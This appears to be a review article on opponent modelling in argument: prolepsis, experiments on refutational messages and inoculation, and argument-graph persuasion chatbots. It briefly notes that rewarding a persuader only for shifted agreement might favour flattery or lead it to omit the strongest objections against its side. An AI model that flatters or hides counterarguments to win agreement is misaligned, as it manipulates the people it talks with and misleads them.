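# Opponent modelling in AI debate: predicting objections and attitudes before arguing

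## What it means to model an opponent in an argument

Opponent modelling means building a representation of another party and using it to predict what that party believes, wants or will do next. The term comes from competitive games. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model as a function that takes part of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about some property of the other agent. The dominant approach in games such as chess was minimax, which uses no such model and chooses each move as if the opponent would always find the best reply. But real players have blind spots, and researchers saw that a program could get better results than minimax by taking them into account.

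People in an argument have more to predict about each other than chess players do, because chess players can both see all the pieces, while a person can hold an objection for a whole conversation without voicing it. In *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues (2013) list five things that a full model of an arguing opponent would contain: beliefs, abilities, preferences, objectives and strategy, though their own system models only beliefs.

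### A charge for driving into the city centre

Suppose a city wants to charge drivers for entering the centre, and an official is trying to win over a resident who drives to work there. The official is the persuader and the resident is the persuadee. The target claim is that the city should bring in the charge.

A counterclaim is a claim that counts against the target claim if the resident accepts it. Examples are "the charge hits people on low wages hardest", "shops in the centre will lose customers" and "the bus from the outer districts takes too long". Anyone who follows local politics could write such a list without having met her.

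Her attitude is how far she agrees with a claim, usually rated on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. She may be certain about the bus because she has timed it, but have only a vague suspicion about the shops. An official who knows this will spend the conversation discussing the bus.

A concern is something the resident cares about that an argument can raise or address, such as money, clean air or getting home in time to collect a child. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, call concerns and beliefs "orthogonal" and give an example of each varying alone. A student who refuses to join a stop-smoking programme may believe that quitting will make him too anxious to eat, or that it will make him overeat. The concerns are the same in both cases, but the health adviser needs a different reply for each belief. A passer-by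 who is probably a professor may accept that a hospital charity pays for both cancer research and hearing equipment, but care more about the research. The resident could likewise fully agree that the charge will clean the air and still oppose it because she is worried about money.

What she says next may differ from what she thinks, so a system could predict her next sentence correctly and still misjudge her attitudes. For example, she may object most to the cost to herself but begin with the small shops because that sounds less selfish. A forecast of her next move helps the official prepare a reply, while an estimate of her attitudes helps the official choose one that might change her mind. Some systems therefore use one component to list her likely objections (a counterclaim predictor) and another to estimate how firmly she holds each one at this point in the conversation (an attitude predictor).

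### Answering objections before anyone makes them

The traditional rhetorical term for using such predictions in an argument is prolepsis, from the Greek *prolambanein*, to anticipate. Douglas Walton (2009), in *Rhetoric and Argumentation in the Beginning of the XXIst Century*, describes it as combining three moves of a dialogue into one. Ordinarily a proponent argues, a respondent objects and the proponent replies. In a proleptic argument, the proponent includes the reply before the respondent has spoken. The reply can be as short as a few words. If the official cites "a transport economist who does no work for the city", the words "who does no work for the city" answer an accusation of bias that nobody has yet made. In work on arguing systems, the more common term is pre-emptive rebuttal.

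Finding the objections is the harder part. Walton points out that familiar types of argument have standard critical questions. For an appeal to an expert there are six: how much the expert knows, whether the field is the right one, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence supports the opinion. An arguer can go through the list and address the questions that could damage the argument. This method fails when an opponent has a counter-argument of her own, which could take almost any form. Walton writes that predicting such a counter-argument would seem to require much knowledge of the context and of the opponent's common strategies.

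Johnson (2007), in *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus*, lists the methods people use in practice. They reread their own argument critically, imagine themselves in the opponent's place, or give the draft to someone who will read it closely. Perhaps the best method is to learn the surrounding debate well enough to know its standard objections. Johnson cautions in a footnote, however, that people who know a subject well and are committed to a side often have blinders that a newcomer lacks.

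Argumentation theory gives two answers to the question of what prolepsis is for. *Addressing Anticipated Countermoves As A Form Of Strategic Manoeuvring* (2006) works within pragma-dialectics, which treats argument as a joint attempt to settle a difference of opinion by critical testing. On that view, an arguer who raises an objection to his own standpoint is testing that standpoint. But he also wants to win, and raising the objection himself lets him present the strongest possible defence.

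Testing a position and defending it call for different objections. Someone testing a position should look for the objections most likely to sink it, including ones he can't answer well. Someone defending it will pick objections he can answer. The paper calls the result a directing effect: an opponent who is still unconvinced has to think of a different objection. The official who deals at length with the shops and leaves out the bus is doing this. Some critics dismiss the technique as a "feint". *Prolepsis* (2007), a paper on handling several viewpoints in one argument, calls that a misunderstanding and describes the technique as a way of finding common ground.

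The strength of the objection the arguer anticipates also matters, as does his response to it. The resident might only doubt that the charge will work, or she might take the opposite standpoint or have an argument against it. The official can mention her objection and move on, or he can try to refute it, and this difference is important in experiments on readers. According to *Addressing Anticipated Countermoves*, giving more arguments for the charge without answering her counter-argument evades the burden of proof.

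An arguer does not have to raise an objection before the opponent does. In a conversation, an official can wait to hear what a resident objects to, but the writer of a leaflet must decide in advance which objections to address. *Mentioning and then refuting an anticipated counterargument* (2010), an Amsterdam dissertation, starts from this contrast.

### Language models, prompts and rewards

Most recent arguing systems build on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. Prompting means giving the program its task in ordinary words, which changes its input but not the program itself.

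*PersuasiveToM* (2025) tests how well language models follow the thinking of the two sides in a persuasive dialogue. It uses a typical prompt, with a statement that one agent is trying to persuade the other to do something, the dialogue so far, and a question with lettered answers. A second version adds an instruction to think step by step. For the driving charge, a prompt might ask for three objections that a commuter would raise. The result will probably be a sensible list for commuters in general, but it may not fit this particular commuter.

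Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the program itself. Developers let it produce many outputs, measure what each one achieves, and adjust the program so that successful outputs become more likely. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) train a persuader this way against a second language model that plays the persuadee. The reward is based mainly on how much the persuadee's agreement changes after the persuader's turn. It therefore favours anything that shifts the persuadee's view, which includes anticipating its objections and might include flattery.

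Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason with them. *BEDA* (2025), a paper on strategic dialogue, also includes predicting behaviour from these mental states in its definition. The official uses theory of mind when he works out that the resident has not heard about the exemption for disabled drivers, and that she would object less if she had. In papers on arguing systems, the term can also refer to a component that supplies estimates of the other side's views. Whether a language model can make good estimates without such a component is a separate question.

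### Choices in building an opponent model

A designer has to decide whether to update the opponent model during the conversation. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods in their field assumed the other agent's behaviour was fixed, because tracking change added complexity. That assumption is poorly suited to persuasion, which aims to change the other party.

Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, compare three simple persuaders. The first never updates its model and keeps talking until it has nothing left to say. The second adds to its model whatever it has told the persuadee. The third does this too, and if the persuadee remains unconvinced, it also removes every hypothesis under which she should already have been convinced. The second and third also stop as soon as, according to their model, they cannot succeed.

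Careful updating does not correct a model that starts out wrong. A simplified version of an example from Black and Hunter shows this for the driving charge. Suppose the resident will accept the charge once she believes that the money goes to buses, that traffic slows the buses, and that disabled drivers pay nothing. At first, she believes only the point about traffic. The system has two hypotheses about her beliefs, and both wrongly include that the money goes to buses. One also includes the point about traffic, and the other includes the exemption for disabled drivers.

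The system tells her about the traffic. She is unconvinced, so it drops the hypothesis under which she would now hold all three beliefs. It then tells her about the exemption. Under the remaining hypothesis she should now agree, but she doesn't, so the system drops that one too. With no hypotheses left, it gives up, although telling her about the money would have convinced her. If her real position had been among the initial hypotheses, the system would have kept it, provided that she reacted honestly and took in what she heard.

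The most direct way to get this information is to ask the resident what she thinks. Han and colleagues call such methods explicit, and call methods that infer her state of mind from the conversation alone implicit. They regard persuasion as a task for implicit methods because the two sides are adversaries. That seems too strong as a general rule, since plenty of people will fill in a questionnaire before an argument. But a system that relies on her answers hasn't predicted anything about her.

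A system can also draw on data about other people. Hadoux and colleagues build their starting model from crowdsourced participants' answers, then update it during the dialogue. Hadjinikolis and colleagues use a record of past arguments. In their example, one agent recommends an Indian restaurant because a chef praised it in the newspaper, and defends the chef by mentioning that he has won a national award. When the next person cites the same chef, the system can infer that this person may also know about the award. It estimates the chance as the share of earlier opponents using the first argument who went on to use the second. After a single conversation every such share is 100 per cent, so the estimates mean little until many people have argued. Hadjinikolis and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

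If there is no answer or record to use, a designer can prompt a language model to guess. Any of these sources will miss something. Rienstra and colleagues (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, allow for this by letting the opponent model include arguments that the system does not know but presumes to exist. The system then chooses its moves with a basic notion of risk.

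Opponent modelling also depends on whom the system is trying to persuade. When the official talks with the resident, the person who objects is also the person to persuade. At a public hearing, a speaker from a motorists' association will oppose the charge whatever happens, while a panel of councillors acts as the judge. Predicting the speaker's next attack helps the official prepare, but the speaker's own attitudes hardly matter, and an objection that the speaker presses hard may not sway the panel. The panel's views are also harder to infer if its members sit in silence. Johnson makes the related point that an arguer typically has "a reading" of a partner in conversation, while some audiences are not present to be asked.

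### Measuring "effective" and "brittle"

For a persuadee, effectiveness has a simple measure, the agreement shift: her agreement with the target claim after the conversation minus her agreement before it. Han and colleagues score agreement from 0 to 4. Because a language model in the persuadee's role may agree both with a claim and with its opposite, they ask about the two separately and combine the answers:

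agreement = 0.5 + (score for the claim − score for its opposite) / 8

The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the persuadee starts at 1 for "the city should bring in the charge" and 3 for "the city should not". Her agreement is 0.25. If she ends at 2 and 1, her agreement rises to 0.625, a shift of 0.375, or 37.5 percentage points. The natural measures for a debate before a judge are the share of debates won or the number of votes that change. For a written argument, readers can say which of two versions they find more convincing.

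None of these numbers is enough by itself to establish that anticipating objections made the persuader successful. A persuader with no opponent model may succeed through clear facts or a pleasant manner. To attribute success to prediction, an experimenter has to test the same persuader with and without it. The experimenter can then give the persuader the persuadee's real views, to separate skill at predicting objections from skill at using them.

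Argumentation is brittle if it loses its effect when the opponent, the number of turns or the objections change. Brittleness can also be measured, by changing one of those conditions while holding the others fixed and seeing how much of the effect disappears. Han and colleagues test their persuader on persuadees and topic collections that were not used in its training, and lengthen the conversation from three turns a side to ten. An experimenter could vary the objections by giving the persuadee one that is not on the persuader's list.

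An argument can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The official who has a good answer about the shops but none about the bus may persuade a whole street of shopkeepers and then fail to persuade the first commuter. This can still happen when the official uses prolepsis to defend a position, but it should happen less often when the official uses it to test the position, because testing involves looking for objections like the one about the bus.

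## Experiments on people with messages that answer objections

Psychologists have tested the effect of raising the other side's objections since the Second World War, mostly by giving everyone in a group the same talk or page of text. A one-sided message contains only arguments for its conclusion. A two-sided message also includes arguments against it. Researchers call a two-sided message refutational if it answers those opposing arguments and non-refutational if it only mentions them. For example, a one-sided leaflet about the driving charge would explain that traffic will fall. A non-refutational leaflet would add that some shopkeepers fear losing customers, and a refutational one would also give sales figures from a city where shops kept their customers.

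The experiments measure immediate persuasion and resistance. Immediate persuasion is how far opinions have moved when the message ends, which corresponds to the agreement shift. Resistance is how much of an opinion remains after somebody later argues against it.

### Immediate persuasion

Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, describes an experiment by Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield on American soldiers. One group heard a fifteen-minute talk arguing that the war with Japan would be long. A second group heard a two-sided version, which added four minutes on American advantages and Japanese weaknesses. Both talks changed opinions a great deal, and neither did better overall. But the two-sided talk worked better on men who had expected a short war, and the one-sided talk worked better on men who had expected a long one. Better-educated men responded more to the two-sided talk, whatever they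 had believed beforehand.

This suggests that a persuader should mention objections to opponents but not to supporters. Later research points instead to whether the message answers the objections it raises. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) reports experiments with 17 different messages. Refutational messages, which raise objections and answer them, persuaded people most. One-sided messages, which leave objections out, came next, and non-refutational messages, which raise objections without answering them, came last. Using many messages strengthens the result, because a single pair of texts can differ in quality for reasons unrelated to objections. The order matched an earlier meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. Researchers also used a meta-analysis to test whether the audience's starting view decides which form works best,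 and the results did not support the idea.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis covered 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to the summary in *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, messages that refuted objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, and their sources seemed more credible. Messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages and did not significantly increase credibility. In advertising, refuting objections made no significant difference, though few studies had tested it.

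So a persuader who mentions an objection without answering it can do worse than one who leaves it out. But the differences are small. In a review of 1,149 studies covering 30 choices in message design, including sidedness, the typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10. If half of an audience is persuadable, that is roughly the difference between persuading 55 people in a hundred and persuading 45. The review's estimated range for where a new study's result would probably fall included effects in both directions. Answering objections helps on average, but it can be the wrong choice for a particular topic and audience.

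### Objections the listener has never heard

An arguer who raises an objection may be telling the listener about it for the first time. Weston, in *Argumentative Message Structure and Prior Familiarity as Predictors of Source Credibility* (1967), tested this risk on 240 students. The topic was the American civil defence programme against nuclear attack, and the arguments concerned fallout, firestorms and recovery afterwards. Weston chose arguments that the students were unlikely to know.

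In the first session, each student read arguments about two of the three issues. Half read arguments for the programme and half against it, so Weston knew which arguments each student had read. A week later, the students read a message that took the opposite side. It covered one of the familiar issues, both of them, or both plus the new one. Some versions gave only supporting arguments, and others also raised and answered the objection on each issue. The table shows the average change in attitude towards the second message's position, on a scale where the largest possible change was 6 points.

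| Issues in the second message | Supporting arguments only | Objections raised and answered |
|---|---|---|
| One familiar issue | 0.135 | 0.590 |
| Both familiar issues | 0.635 | 1.010 |
| Both familiar issues and a new one | 0.615 | 0.460 |

Answering familiar objections helped, but answering an unfamiliar one as well cut the change by more than half, from 1.010 to 0.460, a statistically significant difference. Adding the extra issue to the version with only supporting arguments made almost no difference, so the issue itself did not cause the drop.

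Weston used the same text as the answer to each objection in the refutational version and as the supporting argument in the one-sided version. The refutational version only added a weakened paraphrase of the objection before that text. Even a weak statement of a new objection did harm, although the answer came immediately after it.

Cohen reports a similar pattern from Thistlethwaite and Kamenetzky (1955), in which a message became less persuasive if it included unfamiliar facts supporting the other side or left out facts the audience knew well.

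Weston expected credibility to explain the results, reasoning that a writer who ignores a well-known objection looks biased or ignorant. But the students' ratings of the writer's honesty and competence did not differ significantly between versions. Alternatively, people who read only the opposing case may silently rehearse their own as they read. Weston could not decide between the explanations, and the experiment had only 40 students per condition and one topic.

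Research on misinformation offers some indirect support for the idea that answering an objection may not erase its influence. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of experiments with 6,878 participants, compares the effect of false information with the effect of correcting it. After the correction, the false information still had an effect of between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. The effect was stronger when people had thought up reasons to believe the false claim. These experiments are a harsher test than a leaflet that introduces an objection as a mistake, because participants typically first meet the false claim as if it were true.

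### Resistance to a later attack

Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) added a second stage to the comparison of one-sided and two-sided messages. According to Cohen, participants heard either a one-sided or a two-sided argument that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of each group heard a counter-argument that expanded on the objections in the two-sided version and added some new material.

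The two versions worked equally well on people who heard no counter-argument. Among those who did hear it, the two-sided group held on to the original conclusion better. An experiment that measured only immediate persuasion would have missed this benefit. Drawing on work by Leon Festinger, Cohen cautions that the two-sided version may have started more discussions during the week, which might account for some of the resistance.

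William McGuire explained this kind of resistance by analogy with vaccination. People tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs, so a belief that nobody around them disputes is like a person who has grown up without germs, healthy but without defences. A weakened version of the opposing case should stimulate those defences. Psychologists call this treatment inoculation, and Fransen (2023) describes two parts to it. People first realise that their belief is open to attack, which is known as threat. They then read weak counterarguments together with refutations.

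McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis found that refuting counterarguments in advance protected beliefs better than giving people more reasons to hold them. The attacks in that experiment used the counterarguments that participants had already seen refuted. A real opponent may use different ones, so *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) compared attacks that used the refuted counterarguments with attacks that used new ones.

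The participants were 168 students, who believed they were taking a test of analytical thinking. The messages concerned health beliefs that almost everyone accepted, such as that people should see a doctor every year. A supporting message might explain that check-ups catch illness early. A refutational message might answer the objection that they would overwhelm medical services. An attack then developed either the objections that the student had just seen refuted or two new ones. McGuire measured belief on a 15-point scale. These are the averages when the defence came before the attack:

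| Defence | No attack | Attack with refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutations | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments, then refutations | 12.40 | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutations, then supporting arguments | 12.85 | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Supporting arguments alone produced the strongest belief when nobody attacked it, but they did little to protect it from attack. Refutations alone did not strengthen the belief. They protected it almost completely against the objections they had answered, but failed against new ones. Combining refutations with supporting arguments gave much better protection against new objections.

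Other evidence is more favourable to refutation alone. Papageorgis and McGuire had already found that refuting some counterarguments protects a belief against others, though less well. McGuire suspected that timing explained the difference between the earlier results and the new ones. In the earlier work, people had days between the defence and the attack to think of their own supporting arguments, while the new experiment took place in a single session.

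About fifty years later, researchers pooled the experiments on inoculation and found that refuting some objections protected people's attitudes equally well against those objections and against different ones. Protection declined after two weeks, but it was about as strong immediately as after a moderate delay, which counts against McGuire's explanation. A greater sense of threat did not produce significantly more resistance, although threat is central to the theory. The pooled evidence therefore supports inoculation as a practical technique more strongly than it supports the theory of why it works.

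These findings may not carry over fully to a political argument. McGuire chose beliefs that people rarely hear disputed, and warned that the results might differ for controversial ones. People who already know that a belief is disputed don't need a reminder, so supporting arguments might protect it better than they did in his experiment. Inoculation also usually protects a belief that the person already holds, but an official persuading a resident to accept the driving charge has to create the belief first. The experiment by Lumsdaine and Janis is a closer comparison for that case.

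More recent work has applied inoculation to misinformation. A meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues (2023) covers outcomes such as whether people can tell true information from false and what they choose to share. These outcomes help evaluate a defence against falsehoods, but they don't measure whether someone has changed sides in an argument.

### Choosing which objections to raise

A system should choose which predicted objections to answer by considering whether the listener already knows each one, whether she will hear it from someone else, and whether the system has a good answer.

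Weston's averages allow a rough calculation of how sure a system should be that the listener knows an objection. In the messages about one familiar issue, raising and answering the objection added 0.455 points. Adding an unfamiliar issue and its objection to the longer message took away 0.550. If raising any objection brought the same gain or loss, it would pay only when the chance that the listener already knew it was greater than

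0.550 / (0.455 + 0.550) ≈ 0.55

or about 55 per cent. The longer messages suggest a stricter threshold. Answering two familiar objections there added 0.375 points in total, or about 0.19 each, which raises the threshold to roughly 75 per cent. With such small groups the exact figures mean little, but they show why a list of objections that are merely plausible is a poor guide to what to say.

An estimate of the listener's attitude only partly solves this problem. If a system predicts that the resident disagrees with the claim that shops will lose customers, she may have already considered and rejected it, or she may never have thought about it and would disagree only if asked. Weston's experiment suggests that raising the objection could help in the first case and do harm in the second. Asking people for their reasons reduces the guesswork, and experimenters have tested chatbots that receive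 those reasons before they argue.

The risk of planting a doubt also depends on whether the audience will hear from an opponent. If the resident will hear only from the official, it is best not to raise an objection she has never considered. At a public hearing, the speaker from the motorists' association will probably raise it anyway, so the official risks less by answering it first, and doing so may make the councillors more resistant to it. He should still give positive reasons for the charge, because McGuire's refutations alone failed against new objections.

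In a conversation, the official can also wait for an objection before answering it. McGuire gave half of the defences after the attack, and these worked about as well as those given before it. Refuting the objections used in the attack left belief at 12.31 when the refutations came afterwards and 12.16 when they came first. A persuader that is sure of a chance to reply may therefore lose little by waiting for the other side to raise its objections. This is relevant to ToMAP, whose persuader makes pre-emptive rebuttals more often even though it argues in turns.

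The hardest case is an objection that the system cannot answer. Mentioning it tends to reduce immediate persuasion, so if developers reward a system only for how much a person's agreement has shifted by the end of a conversation, it may learn to leave out the strongest points against its own side. The resident may then agree to the charge but change her mind when a neighbour mentions the bus.

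## Argument-graph systems that model a person's beliefs and concerns

Before language models, persuasion systems had to choose their replies from a stock of arguments that people had prepared, and much of the research was about how to choose well. One approach was to use an explicit opponent model, which stores a number for how strongly the listener believes each argument and a ranking of their concerns. Anyone can read this model and follow each step from prediction to reply, which is much harder with a language model.

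### A debate as a graph

In an argument graph, each node is an argument and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, give an example about British university fees. One argument is that fees keep universities running. Two others attack it, one on the grounds that high fees shut out students from poorer families and the other on the grounds that funding universities is the government's job. A fourth argument attacks the one about government funding, on the grounds that the government would have to raise taxes on people who never went to university.

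If each side makes one point at a time, a conversation is a path through the graph. The system states its target claim, the persuadee picks an argument that attacks it, and the system picks an argument that attacks hers. Arguments one or three steps from the target claim therefore count against it, while those two or four steps away defend it. If she raises several objections at once, the path branches. In one conversation that Hadoux and colleagues report, the user opened with four objections and answered the system's four replies with eight more objections.

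The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who introduced these graphs in 1995, also proposed rules for deciding which arguments are acceptable. Roughly, a set of arguments is acceptable if its members do not attack one another and together they answer every attack from outside. Under these rules, a persuader wins by answering every objection, but a real person can hear all the answers and remain unconvinced. Hadoux and colleagues therefore use Dung's graphs without his rules and instead estimate how strongly the person will believe the target claim at the end.

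### Estimating beliefs and concerns

Hadoux and colleagues wrote 146 arguments by hand about whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year, drawing on newspapers and online forums. They arranged the arguments in two graphs, one for keeping the fees and one for abolishing them.

A belief in this framework is a number from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 means that the person believes the argument to some degree. Eighty people rated each argument. For the argument that everyone should contribute to university education because it is an investment in the whole country's economy, most ratings formed a broad hump around the middle, but some clustered at the two ends. An average would have hidden such disagreements, so Hadoux and colleagues fitted a curve, a mixture of beta distributions, to each argument's ratings to show how common each level of belief is. To estimate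 a new person's belief, the system draws a value at random from the curve.

At least 40 people tagged each argument with up to three concerns from a list that included student finances, fairness and employment. Another 110 people ranked the concerns by importance, on average putting education first, student well-being second and government finances last. They also took a short personality test and gave details such as their age and number of children. Hadoux and colleagues used these answers to train decision trees, which sort people into groups through a series of simple questions. For each pair of concerns, a tree estimates what share of people like a new participant would rank the first above the second. The system can then estimate the participant's priorities without asking about them.

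Only the concerns were tailored to the participant in this way. The starting beliefs came from the whole pool of raters, so two participants with opposite personalities would begin with the same belief curves.

### Three replies to one objection

A small graph for the driving charge shows how the system uses belief values to choose a reply. Suppose the resident's belief in the charge is 0.4, and she objects that the bus takes too long, which she believes at 0.8. The official's system has three possible replies: the charge will pay for express buses (which she would believe at 0.7), the bus saves her more in fuel and parking than the extra minutes are worth (0.9), or the buses are already quick (0.3).

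The objection first reduces her belief in the charge:

0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.08

If the system replies with the express buses, the reply reduces her belief in the objection:

0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24

Because the objection has fallen below 0.5, her belief in the charge recovers. The size of the recovery depends on how little of the objection remains:

0.08 + (1 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.78

The system then scores how well the reply fits her concerns. The first and third replies are about time, and the second is about money. Suppose 80 per cent of people like her care more about time. The concern score is 1 minus the share who prefer the concern the reply leaves out, so a reply about time scores 0.8 and one about money scores 0.2. The reward is the final belief multiplied by the concern score.

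| Reply | Her belief in the reply | Final belief in the charge | Concern score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge pays for express buses | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| The bus saves fuel and parking costs | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| The buses are already quick | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The system chooses the point about express buses, although she finds the one about money more believable. The third reply fails because she doesn't believe it, and under the update rule it even raises her belief in the objection from 0.8 to 0.94.

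These rules are assumptions about how people change their minds. Hadoux and colleagues wanted a claim that survives an attack to be believed less than before, as in the experiments they cite, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. In the example, belief in the charge rises from 0.4 to 0.78 because the resident raised an objection and the system answered it, even though the official has given no positive reason for the charge. In McGuire's experiment on health beliefs, refutations alone did not strengthen a belief, which gives little support for such a large gain.

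### Looking ahead

A reply that works now may invite a stronger objection on the next turn, so the system has to compare whole conversations, and their number grows very quickly with the size of the graph. In a thesis abstract in *The Second Summer School on Argumentation*, edited by Gaggl and Thimm (2016), Tanja Daub reports that methods for planning a persuasion dialogue could handle only about 10 to 15 arguments. She also points out that speakers can put themselves at a disadvantage by making an argument that the opponent can use.

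Hadoux and colleagues used two graphs with more than 100 arguments each. To choose moves, their program used Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play Go. This method samples possible conversations instead of listing them all. The program follows the moves that have done best so far, tries a new one, and simulates the rest of the conversation. It then credits the resulting reward to every move that led there. After 1,000 simulations, it makes the most promising move in the real conversation. Participants waited half a second to five seconds for each reply.

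The opponent model simulates the user's replies in these imagined conversations. For each objection open to her, the program draws a belief value from the curve and keeps the objection only if the value is above 0.5. It ranks the remaining objections by belief and by her likely concerns. Because people sometimes keep an objection to themselves, the program picks at random how many she will voice and takes that many from the top of the list. TreeDebater, a later system, runs a related search over attacks that a language model writes.

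### The student-fees experiment

Each participant first used a slider from −3 to 3 to show how far they opposed or supported abolishing the fees. A chatbot then argued for the other side, and the participant used the slider again. The full system talked with 126 people. Another 119 talked with a baseline that used the same graphs but chose its replies at random. Both groups picked their objections from a menu, which also let them say they disagreed for an unlisted reason.

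| Result | Full system | Random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's side | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the chatbot's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Moved away from the chatbot's side | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Average shift when the chatbot answered every objection | 0.165 | 0.203 |

Hadoux and colleagues concluded that the full system was better because they found a statistically significant change of belief among people who used it but not among those who received random replies. This is weak evidence, because they did not test the two groups against each other. The averages differ by 0.023 on a scale six points wide. The full system moved slightly more people in the right direction, but also more in the wrong one.

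The last row of the table gives a further reason to doubt that matching replies to the person helped. The random system left an objection unanswered in 19 per cent of its conversations, compared with 2 per cent for the full system. In conversations where the chatbot answered every objection, random replies produced the larger shift. Any small advantage of the full system may therefore have come entirely from answering more objections. This reading is tentative because participants were not randomly assigned to complete and incomplete conversations.

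These figures can't show whether the problem was the system's predictions or how it used them, because Hadoux and colleagues did not test it with each participant's real beliefs and priorities. They mention an earlier experiment with 100 participants in which replies chosen to match people's concerns, without considering their beliefs, were more persuasive than random replies.

### Replying to the concern a person has just raised

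A system that has people choose from a menu doesn't have to interpret what they write. Without a menu, a chatbot needs a much larger collection of objections. To recommend exercise to people, for example, it needs their reasons for not exercising. Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) developed ways to collect such objections from people in *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*.

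Chalaguine and Hunter used crowdsourcing to build a graph of 1,288 arguments about university fees. Their bot argued for keeping the fees, and users replied in their own words. The bot converted each message into a list of numbers, found the argument in the graph with the most similar numbers, and replied with one of the arguments that attacked it. If it found no match, it used one of seven general arguments for fees, which people had voted the best of a larger set.

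The study compared two versions of the bot on Facebook, with 50 people each. The baseline chose at random among the attacking arguments. The other version classified the user's message under one of five concerns, such as student finance or employment, and then looked for a reply that addressed the same concern. For example, if someone wrote about graduates' debts, a reply about loans would fit better than one about taxes.

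The difference was much larger than in the experiment by Hadoux and colleagues. Of the 50 people who talked with the concern-matching bot, 23 moved towards its view and one moved away. With the baseline, four moved towards the bot's view and five moved away. The average shift on a five-point scale was 0.62 points with the matching bot and zero with the baseline. More people also found the matching bot's arguments relevant (31 compared with 21), but those who talked with it were no more likely to feel that the bot understood them or dealt with all their points.

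Two features of the design allow other explanations for the gain. The matching bot also fell back on the short list of popular general arguments when the graph held no reply with the right concern, so it probably used them more often than the baseline did. Seven of the twelve arguments in an average chat came from that list, and a few strong ones could account for part of the gain. Chalaguine and Hunter also trained the concern classifier partly on messages from the baseline chats, so the matching bot's group must have chatted later than the baseline group.

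Even if concern matching caused the whole effect, it would not be evidence that predicting objections helps. The bot waited for the user to raise a concern and then stayed on the subject, which a persuader can do without forecasting what the person will say next. According to the survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), Chalaguine and Hunter later built a similar bot around a much smaller graph, which suggests that this kind of persuasion doesn't need a large collection of arguments.

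### Predicting which argument a person will use

Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus began their experiments by testing whether argumentation theory could predict the arguments people use. It predicted them poorly across three settings of increasing complexity. Kraus (2016) summarises the experiments in *Human-Agent Decision-making*.

They then trained a program on records of people's discussions. From the first part of a discussion, the program estimated how likely each known argument was to come next. It predicted people's top three argument choices with 76 per cent accuracy. That is good for a forecast of human behaviour, but a system that prepares for three likely arguments would still fairly often face one it had not prepared for. The figure also covers only arguments already in the program's collection.

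Rosenfeld and Kraus used the predictions in an agent that suggested arguments to someone taking part in a discussion. The agent combined the forecast of what the person would say with rules about which arguments were relevant. People were more satisfied with this agent, and used more of its suggestions, than with agents based on argumentation theory, on the predictions alone or on the relevance rules alone. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, so it supports the claim that a program can predict arguments but provides little evidence about persuasion.

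The conversations collected by Hadoux and colleagues are also evidence against using Dung's rules to predict belief. Under those rules, the researchers' full system would have won every conversation in which it answered all the objections, yet 37.5 per cent of the participants in those conversations moved away from its position.

### Uncertain and nested models

A single best guess about a person hides how unsure the system is. Hadjinikolis and colleagues, whose system learns from past dialogues which arguments tend to go together, calculate a probability for each argument that an opponent has not yet used. Suppose the resident has complained about the slow bus and about parking. In past conversations, 40 per cent of the people who raised the first complaint and 70 per cent of those who raised the second went on to say that the charge is unfair to shift workers. Hadjinikolis and colleagues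 combine the two links as if they were independent:

0.4 + 0.7 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.82

The system would give an 82 per cent chance that she knows the argument about shift workers. If there is also a 60 per cent chance that she knows an argument about small shops, the chance that she knows both is 0.82 × 0.6, or about 49 per cent. Knowing both is the most likely of the four combinations, so the system adds both arguments to its model of her. The number of combinations doubles with each further argument, and calculating the probability for even one argument is slow when many links lead to it. Hadjinikolis and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities from random samples.

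The independence assumption will often be wrong. The same commuters may complain about both the bus and parking, in which case the second complaint adds less information than the formula assumes.

The resident also has expectations about the official, and may suspect that he will promise better buses whatever the council plans to do. In a nested opponent model, the system estimates what the other party thinks about the system. Rienstra and colleagues build recursive models of this kind. They start with a version that treats the opponent model as certain, then add probabilities, and finally allow for arguments the system doesn't know. In simulated dialogues, the richer models improved the system's performance.

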